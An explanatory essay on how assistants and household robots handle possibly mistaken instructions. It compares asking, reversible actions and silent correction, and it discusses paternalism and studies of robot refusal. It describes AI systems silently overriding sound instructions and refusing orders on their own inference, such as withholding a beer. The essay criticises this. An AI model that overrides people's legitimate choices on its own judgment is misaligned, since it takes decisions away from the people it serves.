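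Asking helps only if the agent asks at the right times, which is hard because most instructions are fine. Suppose 2% of the instructions a household robot receives are mistaken, and the robot flags 90% of those but also 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 instructions, it will flag 18 of the 20 mistakes and 49 sound instructions. If it asks about each one it flags, 49 of its 67 questions will be about instructions the person meant. If it silently corrects them instead, it will override 49 sound instructions to fix 18 mistaken ones.

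A robot can ask fewer questions by asking only when a mistake would be serious. *If It's Safe, Don't Ask...* (Leusmann, Schömbs and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for household and other robots, and proposes involving users in risky actions to reduce their frustration. If only one instruction in ten could do lasting harm, and the flags were spread evenly, the 67 questions would fall to about seven.

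### Asking, undoing and silently correcting

The best response depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose someone tells an AI assistant to delete a folder of old photos, and the assistant finds that there is no other copy. There is a 20% chance that the person has forgotten this and would want to keep the photos. Losing them would then be as bad for the person as losing $500. Keeping photos that the person wanted to delete would waste $5 worth of effort. Answering a question from the assistant would take $1 worth of attention, and restoring photos from a bin would take $2 worth of effort.

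| What the assistant does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Deletes the photos permanently | 20% × $500 = $100 |
| Keeps them and says nothing | 80% × $5 = $4 |
| Asks first | $1 |
| Moves them to a bin and tells the person | 20% × $2 = $0.40 |

The reversible action is safest here, because it does no harm when the instruction was right and very little when it was wrong. It also leaves the decision with the person, who gets what they asked for and can change their mind.

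However, this depends on the person noticing in time. If they miss the message half the time and the bin then empties itself, the average cost rises from $0.40 to about $50. Asking also depends on the person's attention. If they click "yes" without reading in 10% of the cases where they would want to keep the photos, the average cost of asking rises from $1 to $11. People who see a warning with every command soon learn to dismiss it, so asking about trivial matters makes important questions less effective.

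Programmers have dealt with this problem for decades. *Correcting human error vs doing exactly what you're told*, a forum question, mentions the command "rm -rf /", which tells a computer to erase everything on it. Some systems refuse to run it unless the user adds an explicit flag. Few people type the flag by accident, so it is stronger evidence of what they want than answering "yes" to a confirmation prompt. The post also points out that critical systems may not have time to ask, in which case they must decide how to interpret a possible mistake.

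Silent correction works best when a mistake is obvious and correcting it wrongly does little harm. In the photo example, if the chance that the instruction was a mistake were above 80%, keeping the photos without saying anything would be better than asking. Few people want their phone to ask about every misspelt word. But a person who doesn't know about a correction can't object to it, and the system doesn't find out whether it was right. If its error model is wrong, it can go on making the same bad correction indefinitely. Asking gives the system new evidence about how often people say things they don't mean. Telling the person about a correction afterwards provides some of the same evidence without making them wait.

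The wording of the question matters too. Someone who wrongly believes that a plate is dishwasher-safe will answer "yes" to "Are you sure?". They may answer differently if the robot tells them that the plate's label recommends washing by hand. This gives them the missing information, so their answer is closer to their underlying preference. A question can also push people towards an answer. If a robot finds no tomatoes and offers only peppers, the person may accept them without having wanted them, much as raters sometimes construct a preference on the spot.

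### Who decides that it was a mistake?

Someone who asks for the blue mug but means the green one will agree at once that they made a mistake. A system that corrects people more freely will eventually correct someone who doesn't agree, and that is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good.

Unusual requests are especially likely to be wrongly corrected. Image generators that struggled to draw a horse riding an astronaut inspired the forum question about human error. Its author speculated that the request looked like a mistaken version of the more familiar astronaut riding a horse. Suppose one user in 1,000 really wants something odd, and five in 1,000 ask for it by accident. A system that corrects all six will be right five times out of six, but it will be wrong every time for the one person who meant it. High average accuracy can therefore hide repeated failures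 for people with unusual tastes. The system could avoid most of these failures by asking each user once and remembering the answer.

Some cases are harder because the person may have conflicting wishes. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. If the owner told the robot last week never to bring alcohol, however much they begged, the robot is following one of the owner's instructions over another, and the owner has at least had a say in which takes priority. If the robot inferred the problem from the number of beers the owner ordered, it is imposing its own view of how the owner should live. Both robots might be right that the owner would be better off without the beer, but the second has much less justification for refusing.

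Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should always give its reasons for refusing, and that users should be able to override some refusals but not others.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
| It endangers other people | An industrial robot could injure nearby workers | No |
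| It endangers the user | A surgeon wants a medical robot to take a risky approach | Yes |
| It would damage the machine | A passenger tells a taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
| It is inefficient | Another robot is already due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user has to show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. This suits the surgeon, who understands the risk and may know more than the robot. It works less well in other cases, such as the paper's example of a bot that refuses to write phishing emails. That request counts as an unethical order, so a user could override the refusal. The people who receive the emails can't consent to the harm any more than the nearby workers can, so the same rule should protect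 them.

The paper is also inconsistent about danger to the user. It describes a blind person telling a robot guide dog to go at a green light, when a driver is about to run the red. It says the user should have no choice in this case, although the general rule would let users accept risks to themselves. One way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the person knows about the risk. The surgeon knows that the approach is risky and wants to proceed, whereas the guide dog's owner doesn't know about the car and there is no time to explain. Stopping the owner is almost certainly what they would want. If they heard about the car and still insisted on crossing, it would be a real question whether stopping them was paternalistic.

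This test works for many of the earlier examples. By this test, the system should tell the owner of the plate about the label and then do what they say, and it should tell the person that there is no other copy of their photos. The test doesn't settle the case of the beer, since the owner already knows the risks and changes their mind from one day to the next. It also doesn't help with a toddler, who wouldn't understand an explanation.

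### What people want from a robot that disagrees

Researchers have asked people how robots should refuse orders, mostly ones that are wrong in some way. In *Stealing Is Wrong… and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) studied orders that were both unethical and beyond the robot's abilities. They varied how serious each problem was and asked participants which response they preferred. The results suggest that a robot should always mention the ethical problem, but mention its own limits only in some situations. A robot that said only that it couldn't carry out a theft might seem willing to help with an easier one.

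Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study of university students with a more diverse group of 200 people online. They confirmed that robots should respond to unethical orders in proportion to how serious the orders are, but should use only some of the ways people express disapproval to each other. *Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026) suggests that people may trust a robot more if its refusal includes something constructive. Horter's robot does this when it offers another ingredient instead of just reporting that there are no tomatoes.

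People also accept more control from a machine in some roles than in others. In *Who's the Boss?* (2026), children were more open to robots taking control in areas where the children felt less competent, or where a robot could take over from an adult. They were willing to give a robot teacher autonomy, but expected a robot they were teaching to defer to them. People can misjudge their own competence, though, and a system that kept correcting someone could make them feel less competent and so more willing to accept its corrections.

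None of these studies measures how people react when a robot overrides an order that was theirs to give, such as one about their own dishes or drink. A useful experiment would have people try four versions of the same assistant over several weeks: one that obeys, one that asks, one that acts reversibly and reports what it did, and one that corrects silently. Some instructions would contain planted mistakes, and others would be unusual but intended. The researchers could then count the mistakes each version prevented and the sound orders it overrode. At the end, they should also show users of the silent version a list of its corrections and ask which ones they would have refused.
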